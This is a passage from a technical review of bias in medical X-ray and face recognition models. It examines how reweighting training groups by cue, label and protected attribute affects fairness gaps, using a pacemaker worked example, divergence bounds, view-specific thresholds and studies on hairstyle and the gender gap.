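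These leftover links cancel out for a model that cannot tell men from women, but a model that recognises sex can use them. Suppose an ill woman has a pacemaker, and the appearance of her lungs favours "ill" by 3 to 2. Multiplying these odds by the pacemaker's odds for women gives 12 to 14 for "ill", so the model wrongly calls her healthy. A healthy man with a pacemaker, whose lungs favour "healthy" by 2 to 1, gets odds of 19 to 14 for "ill", so the model wrongly calls him ill.

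Adding sex to the training groups removes both links, because half of each sex's images are then aligned. This is why the best grouping in the experiment included the audited attribute, even though that attribute was not part of the shortcut.

Alloula and colleagues give a different reason, which is that balancing by cue and label creates an unwanted correlation between the audited attribute and the label. Balancing does not create this correlation in data with the proportions they describe. After resampling, ill men and healthy men each make up 0.186 of the data, and ill women and healthy women each make up 0.314. Men have become scarcer, but half of each sex is still ill, so sex does not predict the diagnosis.

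Their explanation would be right for less symmetrical data. Suppose the pacemaker cue were right for 80% of ill women but 95% of everyone else. Resampling by pacemaker and diagnosis would produce training data in which 56% of the women and 43% of the men were ill, so the model could use sex as a new shortcut.

Finer groups can also make memorisation more likely, because resampling repeats the scarcest images more often. In the X-ray data, the scarcest combinations have about 40 images each. Resampling by pacemaker and diagnosis shows the model each of these images 4 times as often as before, and adding sex raises that to 10 times. The digit dataset has about 750 images in each of its scarcest combinations, and Alloula and colleagues cite the digit results when they say that the eight-group version did best in practice. The shortage of images in other datasets may be one reason why that version's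 average advantage was small.

### Measuring the distance from unbiased data

To compare groupings, Alloula and colleagues calculated how close each one can bring the training data to the unbiased test set, in which all eight combinations have a share of 0.125. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_j P(j)\,\ln\frac{P(j)}{Q(j)}$$

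It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value generally depends on which one comes first. With the unbiased distribution *U* first and the original training data second, it is

$$\tfrac{2}{8}\left(\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.2375}+\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.0125}+\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.2}+\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.05}\right)=0.527$$

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Its largest term by far comes from the men's conflicting images, which are a tenth as common as in the unbiased data. Resampling by sex leaves the divergence at 0.527, while resampling by cue and label lowers it to 0.113 and by all three variables to zero.

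Alloula and colleagues report these values, but their printed formula has the distributions in the opposite order, KL(*P*<sub>w</sub> ‖ *U*). That formula gives about 0.344 for the original data and 0.098 for balancing by cue and label. Grouping by sex can then reduce the divergence slightly, to 0.332, with a mix of about 43% men and 57% women. This is still more than three times the figure for cue and label, so the error does not affect their conclusion.

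The order would matter a great deal if the archive had no conflicting images. The version they calculated would then be infinite, while the one they printed would be only 0.69. The infinite value describes the developers' position better, because no weighting can make up for having no images of ill patients without pacemakers.

The calculation also explains why training groups with many wrong labels still helped. To create errors, Alloula and colleagues replaced some of the cue-and-label group labels at random, in proportion to how common each group was. When they replaced half, resampling produced an even blend of the balanced data and the original data. The share of conflicting examples was therefore about 31%, halfway between 50% and 12.5%, and the divergence was 0.189. With 10% of the labels replaced, the divergence was 0.116, hardly more than with perfect labels. In the experiments,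 resampling and group DRO likewise got noticeably worse only when more than 10% of the labels were wrong.

### What the distance implies about errors

A standard result in learning theory connects the distance between two distributions to the errors of a model *h*:

$$\mathrm{err}_U(h)\le \mathrm{err}_w(h)+\mathrm{TV}(P_w,U)$$

The model's error rate on unbiased data is at most its error rate on the reweighted data plus the total variation distance between the two datasets. This distance is half the sum, over the eight combinations, of the absolute difference between each combination's shares in the two datasets. It is 0.375 with standard training, 0.171 after balancing by cue and label, and zero after balancing by all three variables.

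A model that uses only pacemakers to make its predictions is wrong on 12.5% of the archive and 50% of the unbiased data, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Once the developers balance the data by pacemaker and diagnosis, the model's training error is also 50%, so training no longer favours it.

Alloula and colleagues replace the total variation distance with the square root of half the KL divergence, which is never smaller. This gives 0.513 for standard training and 0.238 for cue and label. The first figure is no guarantee in a yes-or-no task, where guessing is wrong half the time. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) gives a reason for avoiding total variation, which tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from a limited sample. Here the eight shares are known and nothing has to be estimated, so total variation would have been simpler and more informative.

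One of the papers they cite for the link to KL divergence has the order that matches their numbers. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound on a model's loss in which the distribution of the test data comes first:

$$\ell_{\text{test}}\le \ell_{\text{train}}+M\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{test}}\,\|\,P_{\text{train}})}$$

Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and *M* is the largest value the loss can take. With *M* = 3, an example from the paper, the added term is 0.71 even after balancing by cue and label. A model that gives every patient a 50% chance of being ill has a loss of 0.69, so this bound also guarantees very little.

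These are all upper bounds on the error, so lowering one does not necessarily reduce the error, and a model's error can be far below its bound. Standard training had the same divergence of 0.527 on every dataset, yet its accuracy on unbiased data was about 20 points higher for faces than for X-rays.

The bounds also depend on what stays the same between training and testing. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the original result has a further term for differences between training and test data in how the same input is labelled. Alloula and colleagues assume no such differences. Because the eight combinations include the diagnosis, their calculation must instead assume that the X-rays within each combination look the same in training as in use. A new scanner, or patients at a later stage of the disease, would violate that assumption.

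A further problem is that err<sub>w</sub> is the error rate on new examples with the reweighted proportions. A model that has memorised 40 images has a low error on those images but may still do badly on others like them. Alloula and colleagues attribute differences in the bound mainly to the divergence because all their models had similarly low training error, but err<sub>w</sub> may still have differed between them. According to *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers*, models that memorise their training data also stop responding to weights if trained long enough, so even exactly the right weights might change little.

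The empirical evidence is stronger than the bound. Alloula and colleagues compared each grouping's divergence with the resulting AUROC on unbiased data and found correlations with magnitudes between 0.73 and 0.97. For faces, the correlations were −0.825 with group DRO and −0.930 with resampling. For the digit data with a weaker cue, they were −0.967 and −0.987, respectively. The negative values mean that a smaller divergence went with a higher AUROC.

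The divergences behind these high correlations take only a few values. For group DRO, six of the 15 groupings are at 0.527, eight lie between 0.113 and 0.118, and one is at zero. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between groupings that separate aligned from conflicting examples and those that do not, rather than a smooth relationship. Knowing only whether a grouping separates them would probably have predicted performance almost as well. Resampling provides slightly better evidence of a gradual effect, since its groupings with many wrong labels fall in between.

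For group DRO, the divergences describe the best weights the method could choose in theory, and Alloula and colleagues note that it may never reach them.

### Choosing the target

The calculations so far take the unbiased test set as the target. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) describes the usual way to set group weights, which uses how often each group occurs in both the training data and the test data. Developers therefore have to know, or guess, how common each group will be among the patients where the hospital uses the model.

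A different target can reverse the ranking of the groupings. Suppose the pacemaker cue is right for 80% of the patients of each sex at a new hospital, with everything else as before. The original archive is now closest to the target, with a divergence of 0.070, compared with 0.193 after balancing by all three variables and 0.240 after balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis. To match the new hospital exactly, the developers would count the men's conflicting images four times, reduce the weight of the men's aligned images slightly and leave the women's images as they are.

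Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that they could do this analysis only because they knew how the distribution would change and attributed the whole change to the eight shares. They expect that such assumptions will rarely hold in practice, and recommend the calculation as a starting point for choosing groups.

### When groups mix aligned and conflicting examples

In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced the question of whether weighting the training groups can recover an unbiased distribution. They call a set of groups clean if each group contains a single combination of cue and label, and imperfect if the groups mix these combinations and no weights can make the combinations equally common.

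They illustrate the problem with two groups of equal size. In terms of pacemakers, and with pacemakers equally common in both groups, their example looks like this:

| Share of patients who are ill | With a pacemaker | Without a pacemaker |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 0% |

The healthy patients with pacemakers, whose data could reduce a model's reliance on the cue, are all in group 2. But group 2 also contains many healthy patients without pacemakers, whose data increase that reliance. If group 1 has weight *q*, the share of ill patients is 0.5 + 0.5*q* among those with a pacemaker and 0.5*q* among those without. The difference is 50 percentage points for every value of *q*, so group DRO cannot reduce it.

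Zhou and colleagues built a similar conflict into CelebA, where blond men are scarce. They grouped all 1,387 blond men with 1,387 dark-haired men and 48,749 dark-haired women. Even with all the weight on that group, blond men would make up only 2.7% of the training data, and the model would learn that women have dark hair.

The experiments also used MultiNLI, in which words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction, and a collection of tweets in which dialect is a cue for whether a tweet is abusive, hateful, spam or normal. The imperfect groups for the tweets were the four dialects, which a developer with only dialect labels might well use. The table gives accuracy for the combination of cue and label where the model did worst, averaged over five runs.

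| Data | Standard training | Group DRO, clean groups | Group DRO, imperfect groups | Group-conditional DRO, imperfect groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

With imperfect groups, group DRO did about as well as standard training. Resampling the tweets by dialect alone did worse, at 26.1%, but resampling by dialect and label reached 55.4%. As with pacemakers, the right attribute helped only when combined with the label.

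The last column shows group-conditional DRO, the remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose. It weights each example as well as each group, so the mix inside a group is no longer fixed. About once per pass through the data, the algorithm sorts each group's examples by loss and raises the weight of those with the highest loss. If a model relies on a cue, these tend to be the examples that contradict the cue.

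In the CelebA group that contains the blond men, the chosen settings give a weight of 10 to the 7% of images on which the model does worst and about 0.3 to the rest. That 7% is about 3,600 images, enough to include every blond man. In larger groups, the algorithm raises the weight of a smaller fraction of images so that the majority does not dominate.

The gains came with lower accuracy for other people. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.8% with group DRO to 89.3%, and on the tweets it fell from 79.6% to 72.0%. An example can also have a high loss because someone labelled it wrongly, and raising its weight then teaches the model the mistake.

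Later methods also let weights vary within groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) presents a method that gave the two conflicting groups in Waterbirds average weights of 6.3 and 10.2, where 1 means no change. Within the aligned groups, it gave a waterbird in front of a mixture of land and water more weight than a waterbird on open water. Weighting whole groups could not make that distinction, because group labels record the background only as "land" or "water".

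Zhou and colleagues also tested their method without attribute labels in training, using eight clusters of tweets that an algorithm had grouped by similar wording. Their method's worst-group accuracy was 45.1%, though it varied widely between runs, compared with about 34% for both standard training and group DRO. In all these experiments, they chose which version of each model to keep by its accuracy on the clean groups in the validation data. Developers doing the same would still need to know the cue and label it in that data.

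## Does correcting on another attribute work outside constructed data?

Alloula and colleagues knew which attribute caused the gap because they had built it into their data. Developers with ordinary data first have to find such an attribute. In chest X-rays, the direction of the beam may explain part of a gap between racial groups, and in face recognition, hairstyle may explain part of a gap between men and women.

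Researchers usually test such an explanation by rebalancing the test data so that the attribute is equally common in both groups, as Olesen and colleagues did with chest drains. If the gap disappears, the attribute probably explains it. But rebalancing the test data doesn't change the model or the errors it makes on real patients. To close the gap, developers have to change the decision threshold, the training data or the model.

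### A separate threshold for each X-ray view

Frontal chest X-rays come in two views. In the posteroanterior view, the beam enters through the patient's back, usually while the patient stands. In the anteroposterior view, it enters through the chest, which lets staff use a portable machine at the bedside. Patients too ill to stand tend to get the anteroposterior view, so a model can use the view as a cue to disease.

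Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models were more likely to falsely call Black, Hispanic, female and younger patients healthy, which the researchers call underdiagnosis. In MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, the underdiagnosis rate differed by 12.2 points between groups defined by both race and sex. Lotfinia and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a difference of about 1.7 points, or roughly 3.6 after their adjustment for repeated images of the same patients. But part of the gap may come from other differences between the groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite work in which such disparities tended to disappear once researchers controlled for age, sex and the mix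 of diseases.

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter corrected for the x-ray view by choosing a separate threshold for each view. This reduced the difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups. Lotter also found that technical settings such as the view contribute a lot to a model's ability to recognise race, as one would expect if some racial groups are x-rayed in one view more often than others.

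To illustrate the correction with an invented example, suppose a model scores how likely a patient is to be healthy and classifies everyone who scores above a threshold as healthy. Among ill patients, 70% of group A and 50% of group B have anteroposterior images.

| Ill patients wrongly cleared | One threshold | One threshold per view |
|---|---|---|
| Anteroposterior view | 10% | 19% |
| Posteroanterior view | 40% | 19% |
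| Group A | 19% | 19% |
| Group B | 25% | 19% |

With one threshold, the gap between the groups is (0.7 − 0.5) × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.06, or 6 points. This is the gap formula from earlier, with view in place of the pacemaker. Separate thresholds for the two views make the second factor zero, so the gap closes. Group B gains and group A loses nothing, but false alarms become more common among healthy patients with posteroanterior images and less common among those with anteroposterior images.

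The correction never uses race, so it avoids the legal difficulty of judging patients of different races by different standards. It is also easier to apply than Kina and Petersen's adjustment for chest drains, because hospitals usually record the view with each image, whereas someone has to look for a drain. But it removes only the part of the gap that comes from view. If the model also clears ill patients in group B more often than ill patients in group A with the same view, that difference remains.

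### Race differences within one hospital and one view

Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups within a single X-ray view but did not test a correction. They built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine existing encoders. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of positive cases in the validation data. Two of their datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, recorded race, and each came from one hospital.

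For each model, they took the difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values. This difference is above zero even when a model performs equally well for every group, because each group's value comes from a limited sample. They therefore resampled the patients 1,000 times to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. Resampling patients rather than images mattered. When they shuffled race at random among patients, a test that treated every image as independent gave a *p*-value below 0.05 for 52% of the differences in false positive rates, compared with 5% for their own test.

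| Race difference in 117 models | Both hospitals together | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, median | 21.0 points | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Expected by chance | 3.0 points | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Models with a significant difference | 117 | 107 | 54 |
| AUROC, median | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Expected by chance | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant difference | 40 | 0 | 0 |

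Some of the difference in false positives in the combined data came from differences between the hospitals. Among patients without pneumothorax, one model flagged the disease in 34% of images of Asian patients and 11% of images of Hispanic or Latino patients. More than three quarters of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, and all the Hispanic or Latino patients came from MIMIC-CXR, so this comparison is largely between two hospitals. Within each hospital the differences were smaller, but they were still larger than chance would explain in most models at MIMIC-CXR and almost half at CheXpert.

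The lack of significant AUROC differences in MIMIC-CXR doesn't rule out a moderate race difference in how well the models rank patients. The median difference was about the same as in the combined data, but it was no longer significant because there were fewer patients, which raises the difference expected by chance. A typical model would have needed a difference of about 0.082 to reach significance, even before correcting for testing many models.

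The race difference in false positives persisted within a single view. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated it separately in each hospital, averaged the results, and then repeated this with finer divisions of the patients:

| Patients divided by | Models with a significant race difference in false positives |
|---|---|
| Hospital | 114 of 117 |
| Hospital and view | 102 of 117 |
| Hospital and age band | 103 of 117 |
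| Hospital, view and age band | 88 of 117 |

View therefore cannot explain the whole difference in most of these models. The fall from 114 to 102 does not show how much of the difference view explains, because dividing patients more finely makes any difference harder to detect. The averages also do not show which group fared worst. If a model wrongly flagged White patients most often in one view and Asian patients most often in the other, both differences would count toward the average, although a hospital that used both views might see little difference overall.

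These results do not contradict Lotter's. Lotter reduced a racial gap in how often a model called ill patients healthy, while Lotfinia and colleagues' clearest result is about healthy patients flagged as ill. They found no significant racial difference in the share of ill patients detected at either hospital, possibly because there were far fewer ill patients to compare. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, for example, the models detected a median of 50% of positive cases in Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% in White patients.

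In the same age group, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13% of negative cases in Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% in White patients. Groups with fewer false alarms generally also had more missed disease. In MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest detection rate in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. This happens when a model gives one group higher scores overall.

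A separate threshold for each racial group could correct such a shift, and Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers examine thresholds before retraining a model. But a hospital that did this would use race in every diagnosis. Thresholds based on view avoid that, but they leave whatever difference remains among patients with the same view.

### Sex differences in the same models

Sex differences followed a similar pattern. Of the five datasets, only PadChest, from Spain, had significant differences in AUROC, and these appeared in 8 of 54 models. Seven of the eight models detected an enlarged heart, and their AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women than for men.

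| Dataset | Models with a significant sex difference in false positives |
|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 93 of 117 |
| CheXpert | 55 of 117 |
| PadChest | 46 of 54 |
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 36 of 90 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 0 of 54 |

When the researchers divided the chest X-ray patients by hospital, view and age, the sex difference in false positives remained significant in 101 to 107 of the 117 models, depending on the division. View evidently did not account for most of the difference.

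The lack of a significant AUROC difference in CheXpert does not contradict the gap in pneumothorax detection that Olesen and colleagues attributed to drains. They tested whether the gap was consistent between runs, while Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the difference was larger than one would expect between samples of patients. In the second test, a difference typically had to be about 0.035 to be significant, even when averaged over hospitals. A gap of 0.016, the size in the worked example on drains, would probably have gone undetected.

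### Balancing by race or cropping the image

Lotfinia and colleagues also tried balancing training data by race, the protected attribute itself. They compared encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each racial category with encoders trained on the ordinary mix. The race difference in false positives changed significantly in only 15 of 78 matched comparisons, rising in 7 and falling in 8.

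This is weaker evidence against balancing by race than it looks. The balanced set had less than a sixth as many images as the ordinary set, and the final classifiers and thresholds still came from ordinary data. The median difference within hospitals was 9.3 points with an untrained encoder with random settings, 8.9 with encoders trained on ordinary data, and 9.6 with encoders trained on balanced data. The difference therefore seems to depend little on the encoder, and balancing the data for the final classifier might have had more effect.

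Sutariya and Petersen changed the images instead. Models can recognise race from features spread across a whole X-ray, so the researchers tried removing everything outside the lungs, either by cropping the image to a box around them or by masking the rest. They also tried adjusting local contrast. None of these methods needs anyone to know a patient's race. They trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on both that dataset and CheXpert, where they obtained these results:

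| Images | AUROC for recognising race | AUROC for diagnosis | Race gap in diagnostic AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Everything but the lungs masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Local contrast adjusted | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Cropping narrowed the race gap by about 0.01 with almost no loss of accuracy. On MIMIC-CXR, however, the gap grew from 0.033 to 0.035. The paper gives no margin of error for these gaps, and the changes are small enough to be due to chance.

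The table also gives little evidence that cropping worked by hiding race. Masking removed the most information about race but left the gap unchanged, while the contrast adjustment removed none and narrowed the gap almost as much as cropping did. This fits Brown and colleagues' results for age.

### Can hairstyle explain the gender gap in face recognition?

A face recognition system scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. It makes a false match when it accepts photographs of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of one person. Researchers have reported since 2002 that such systems are less accurate for women than for men, and recent systems make more errors of both kinds for women.

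Hair could cause both. Beards vary a lot between men, which makes different men look less alike and false matches rarer. Women's hair covers more of the face on average and covers different parts in different photographs, which can make two pictures of the same woman look less alike.

Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, tested this by choosing which photographs to test on. They used MORPH, a collection of mugshots, and a smaller set of their own, and dropped everyone who was bald or had facial hair. For each woman's photograph, they then looked for a man's in which hair covered nearly the same part of the image, and kept the pair only if the overlap was at least 80% of the combined hair area.

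They measured the gap between women's and men's similarity scores with d-prime, the distance between two averages relative to the typical spread:

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

Here μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, so a d-prime of zero means that women and men have the same average score. The researchers tested the widely used ArcFace system and another system trained on equal numbers of women and men.

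| System and photographs | Different people, before | Different people, after | Same person, before | Same person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, Caucasian (MORPH) | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| ArcFace, African-American (MORPH) | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| ArcFace, Caucasian (own set) | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |
| Gender-balanced, Caucasian (MORPH) | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.260 | 0.028 |
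| Gender-balanced, African-American (MORPH) | 0.410 | 0.085 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| Gender-balanced, Caucasian (own set) | 0.204 | 0.023 | 0.261 | 0.091 |

The gap shrank in every row, for both kinds of pair. The evidence is strongest for pairs of different African-American people. When the researchers drew random samples of the same size without balancing hairstyle, ArcFace's gap for these pairs averaged 0.503, with a standard deviation of 0.019. With hairstyle balanced, the gap was 0.129, almost 20 standard deviations lower.

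The figures near zero for photographs of the same person are less reliable. Only 684 photographs of Caucasian men remained out of more than 35,000, and they showed 522 different men, so few pairs showed the same man. In random samples of this size, the gap averaged 0.402 with a standard deviation of 0.252. The balanced result of 0.004 is only 1.6 standard deviations below that average, so its closeness to zero is partly luck. Bhatta and colleagues acknowledge that some of these results may be unreliable.

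Balancing other features had been less successful. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero and colleagues (2020) balanced MORPH photographs for pose, expression, make-up and hair over the forehead, separately and together, but the gender gap in accuracy remained.

Results also differ for less controlled photographs. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, compared only pairs of photographs from everyday settings in which nearly the same part of the face was visible. For two photographs of the same person, this reduced the gender gap by 24% on average. For photographs of different people, the gap fell by 27% among Black people but rose by 88% among White people and 152% among Indian people. Some of these gaps were small to begin with, so that with ArcFace, for example, the gap for White people rose only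 from 0.024 to 0.040.

Wu and Bowyer then dropped all the men with facial hair, as Bhatta and colleagues had done. The gender gap for photographs of the same person grew instead of shrinking further, and among Black and Indian people it became much larger than in the original data. Facial hair clearly affects the gap, but excluding men who have it from the test does not always narrow it.

### Searching for attributes that remove the gap

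Kurz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On the “Illusion” of Gender Bias in Face Recognition*, arrived at hairstyle through a search rather than choosing it in advance. They had labels for 40 attributes, such as hair colour, glasses and beards, on 3.3 million photographs of over 9,000 people. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> possible combinations, too many to try, so they first merged closely related attributes, such as wearing lipstick and wearing earrings, which left 27. A program then built combinations one attribute at a time, keeping at each step the additions that did best on a mixture of fairness, accuracy and the number of photographs left.

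For ArcFace, the fairest result came from the combination that kept only photographs of people who were not overweight and did not have blond, grey or black hair. For FaceNet, an older system, it came from excluding photographs of people who were overweight or had grey hair, glasses or a covered forehead. The table shows how often each system failed to match two photographs of the same person, at a threshold that let through one false match in a thousand.

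| System and photographs | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, all photographs | 6.84% | 7.84% | 1.00 point |
| ArcFace, fairest combination | 5.94% | 5.93% | 0.01 points |
| FaceNet, all photographs | 33.32% | 42.68% | 9.36 points |
| FaceNet, fairest combination | 40.92% | 40.96% | 0.04 points |

ArcFace made fewer errors for both sexes on the filtered photographs. For FaceNet, the gap closed mainly because the men's photographs that passed the filter were harder to match. Filtering the photographs changed neither system, so FaceNet would be no more accurate for women using it.

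Kurz and colleagues conclude that the gender gap probably comes from attributes associated with gender rather than gender itself. Their search gives only limited support for this, because they chose combinations that had a small gap, and among so many candidates some will have one by chance. A fair test would apply the chosen filters to photographs of new people. The researchers applied each system's ten best filters to the other system, but used the same collection of photographs. All ten of ArcFace's filters made FaceNet fairer, and eight of FaceNet's made ArcFace fairer, though the improvement was usually smaller than in the original system. The benefit therefore carries over between systems, but it may depend on this dataset.

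Filtering the data to people among whom there is no gap also does not explain the gap. Under Pfohl and colleagues' condition, described earlier, an attribute explains a gap only if the gap disappears both among people who have the attribute and among people who do not. ArcFace's fairness score, where 1 means equal error rates, was 0.959 on all photographs. It was 0.990 on photographs of people without a receding hairline, but only 0.788 on photographs of people with one. The score was below 0.959 both for people with black hair and for people without it.

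### Balancing the training data for facial hair

If hairstyle explains part of the gender gap, developers might try to close it by training on a better mix of hairstyles. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, varied the balance of facial hair in training data. They found 5,000 men with 12 clean-shaven and 12 bearded photographs each, and built 13 training sets that ranged from all clean-shaven to all bearded. Each set contained 12 photographs of every man and the same 60,000 photographs of women.

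They tested the systems only on men, comparing pairs of photographs in which both, one or neither showed facial hair. They used d-prime to measure how well a system separates pairs of the same person from pairs of different people, so a higher value is better, the opposite of its use by Bhatta and colleagues. The table gives d-prime for the worst of the three kinds of pair, and the difference between the best and the worst.

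| Training photographs of each man | African-American men, worst | Difference | Caucasian men, worst | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bearded | 5.12 | 0.79 | 4.52 | 0.98 |
| 6 bearded, 6 clean-shaven | 5.18 | 0.82 | 5.00 | 0.65 |
| 12 clean-shaven | 5.17 | 0.58 | 4.76 | 0.60 |

Balancing did not remove the difference, and the all-clean-shaven set produced a smaller difference than balancing did for both groups of men. But balancing gave the best worst-group performance for Caucasian men. Ozturk and colleagues emphasise the differences between pairs and conclude that balanced training does not significantly mitigate the bias, though a developer who cared most about the worst-served pairs could reasonably disagree.

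How the researchers balanced the data also mattered. In a second set of experiments, they showed each man either always bearded or always clean-shaven and varied the number of each. Systems trained this way always did worse than those trained on men who appeared both ways. The reason may be the same as for pacemakers. In face recognition the label is the person's identity, so if a man always has a beard in training, the beard is a cue to who he is. Showing every man both ways balances the cue within each label, as grouping by cue and label does, while having equal numbers of bearded and clean-shaven men balances it only across the whole dataset.

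Even that left a difference, which suggests that reliance on a shortcut is not the only problem. A beard hides part of the face, and growing one changes a man's appearance, so some pairs are harder to match however the system was trained. Systems trained on more data, up to 12 million photographs, were more accurate on every kind of pair, but the difference between kinds grew. A model can be less accurate on some images because it relies on a misleading cue or because the images contain less information, and the gap formula does not distinguish these causes. Training on different groups can reduce the first problem but cannot recover information hidden by hair.

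This experiment doesn't show whether balancing hairstyles in training would narrow the gender gap, because the researchers did not compare men with women. They also studied only facial hair, and hair that covers women's faces may matter more for photographs of the same person.

Balancing the training data by gender, the more obvious correction, has not worked well so far. Albiero and colleagues trained a system from scratch on equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of photographs of each, and the gap persisted. In Bhatta and colleagues' comparison on the original photographs, the gender-balanced system had a smaller gap than ArcFace in two of six cases and a larger one in four. The two systems used different training data, so gender balance may not explain these differences.

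### Explaining a gap and closing it

The table sorts the main results by what the researchers changed. Only changes to the threshold, the training data or the model's input images count as mitigation.

| What changed | Study | Attribute | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Bhatta and colleagues | Hairstyle | Gender gap mostly disappeared |
| Test data | Wu and Bowyer | Visible part of the face | Gender gap shrank for some pairs and grew for others |
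| Test data | Kurz and colleagues | Combinations of attributes | Gender gap almost disappeared in selected photographs |
| Test data | Lotfinia and colleagues | Hospital, view and age | Race gap in false positives remained in most models |
| Threshold | Lotter | X-ray view | Race gap in underdiagnosis shrank |
| Images | Sutariya and Petersen | Area outside the lungs | Race gap shrank slightly in one of two datasets |
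| Training data | Ozturk and colleagues | Facial hair | Differences between kinds of pair remained; gender gap not measured |
| Training data | Albiero and colleagues | Gender | Gender gap remained |

The largest reductions came from changing the test data, which is also the easiest change to make. Researchers can leave out photographs of bearded men, but an airport that uses face recognition cannot exclude bearded travelers. Lotter's is the best example of an actual correction, but it changed only the threshold, so it does not show that training on groups defined by view would also work.

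A similar correction might help in face recognition. Ozturk and colleagues found that when only one of two photographs shows a beard, the similarity score falls, whether or not both are of the same man. A shared threshold is therefore stricter for these pairs, and a separate threshold could offset this. It could not fully correct the problem for Caucasian men, because their scores for the same man and for different men also overlap more in these pairs.

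None of these studies repeated Alloula and colleagues' comparison on data with a naturally occurring cue. Repeating it would mean training one X-ray model with groups based on view and diagnosis and another with groups based on race and diagnosis, then comparing both across racial groups on the same patients. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record view and race, so researchers could run this experiment without new labelling.

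## When does correcting on another attribute fail or do harm?

Grouping by a cue removes only the part of a gap that the cue causes. If a hospital's model does worse for women because the training labels for women are wrong more often, balancing the images by pacemaker and diagnosis may leave the gap unchanged. Even when a cue does cause the gap, correcting for it can lead to errors from a second cue. Some methods also close a gap by making the model worse for everyone.

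### Causes other than a cue

Jones and colleagues use a causal graph to sort the ways a dataset can differ between groups. An X-ray contains signs of disease and signs of the patient's sex. Jones and colleagues call a dataset unbiased if the signs of sex don't help predict the label once the signs of disease are known. Three kinds of difference break this condition. In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one sex. In a presentation disparity, the disease looks different in men and women. In an annotation disparity, people or software label the disease differently in men and women. Each disparity can arise directly or through the selection of patients.

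Developers who compared only the sexes would find no such difference in the hospital's archive, where half of each sex is ill. But 87.5% of patients with a pacemaker are ill, compared with 12.5% of patients without one. The taxonomy is therefore more useful if developers apply it to every attribute they have, protected or not.

The table adds two causes, scarcity and difficulty, and gives the training groups that could help in each case.

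| Cause of a gap between men and women | Training groups that could help |
|---|---|
| A cue is right more often for one sex | Cue and label, or cue, label and sex |
| Too few images of one sex | Sex, if images of the other sex are a poor substitute |
| Disease more common in one sex, but only in the training data | Sex and label |
| Disease looks different in men and women | Sex, with a separate head for each |
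| Labels wrong more often for one sex | None; the images need new labels |
| Disease harder to see in one sex | None; the model needs better images or other information |

Whether to correct a difference in prevalence between groups depends on whether it will persist where people use the model. Jones and colleagues describe a skin cancer dataset in which some racial groups have less access to dermatologists, so race predicts the biopsy result among the patients who do see one. Resampling can remove that link. In brain scans, age predicts Alzheimer's disease because it is a real risk factor, so ignoring age would make a model needlessly less accurate. The two datasets could look the same statistically, so developers need to know how the data came about.

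A correction can also stop working when a model is used on different patients. Yang and colleagues' methods, which used protected attributes, closed gaps on X-rays from the Boston hospital that supplied the training data. According to Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, when the researchers tested the corrected models on data from five other hospitals, overall accuracy stayed high, but some of the models had large gaps again.

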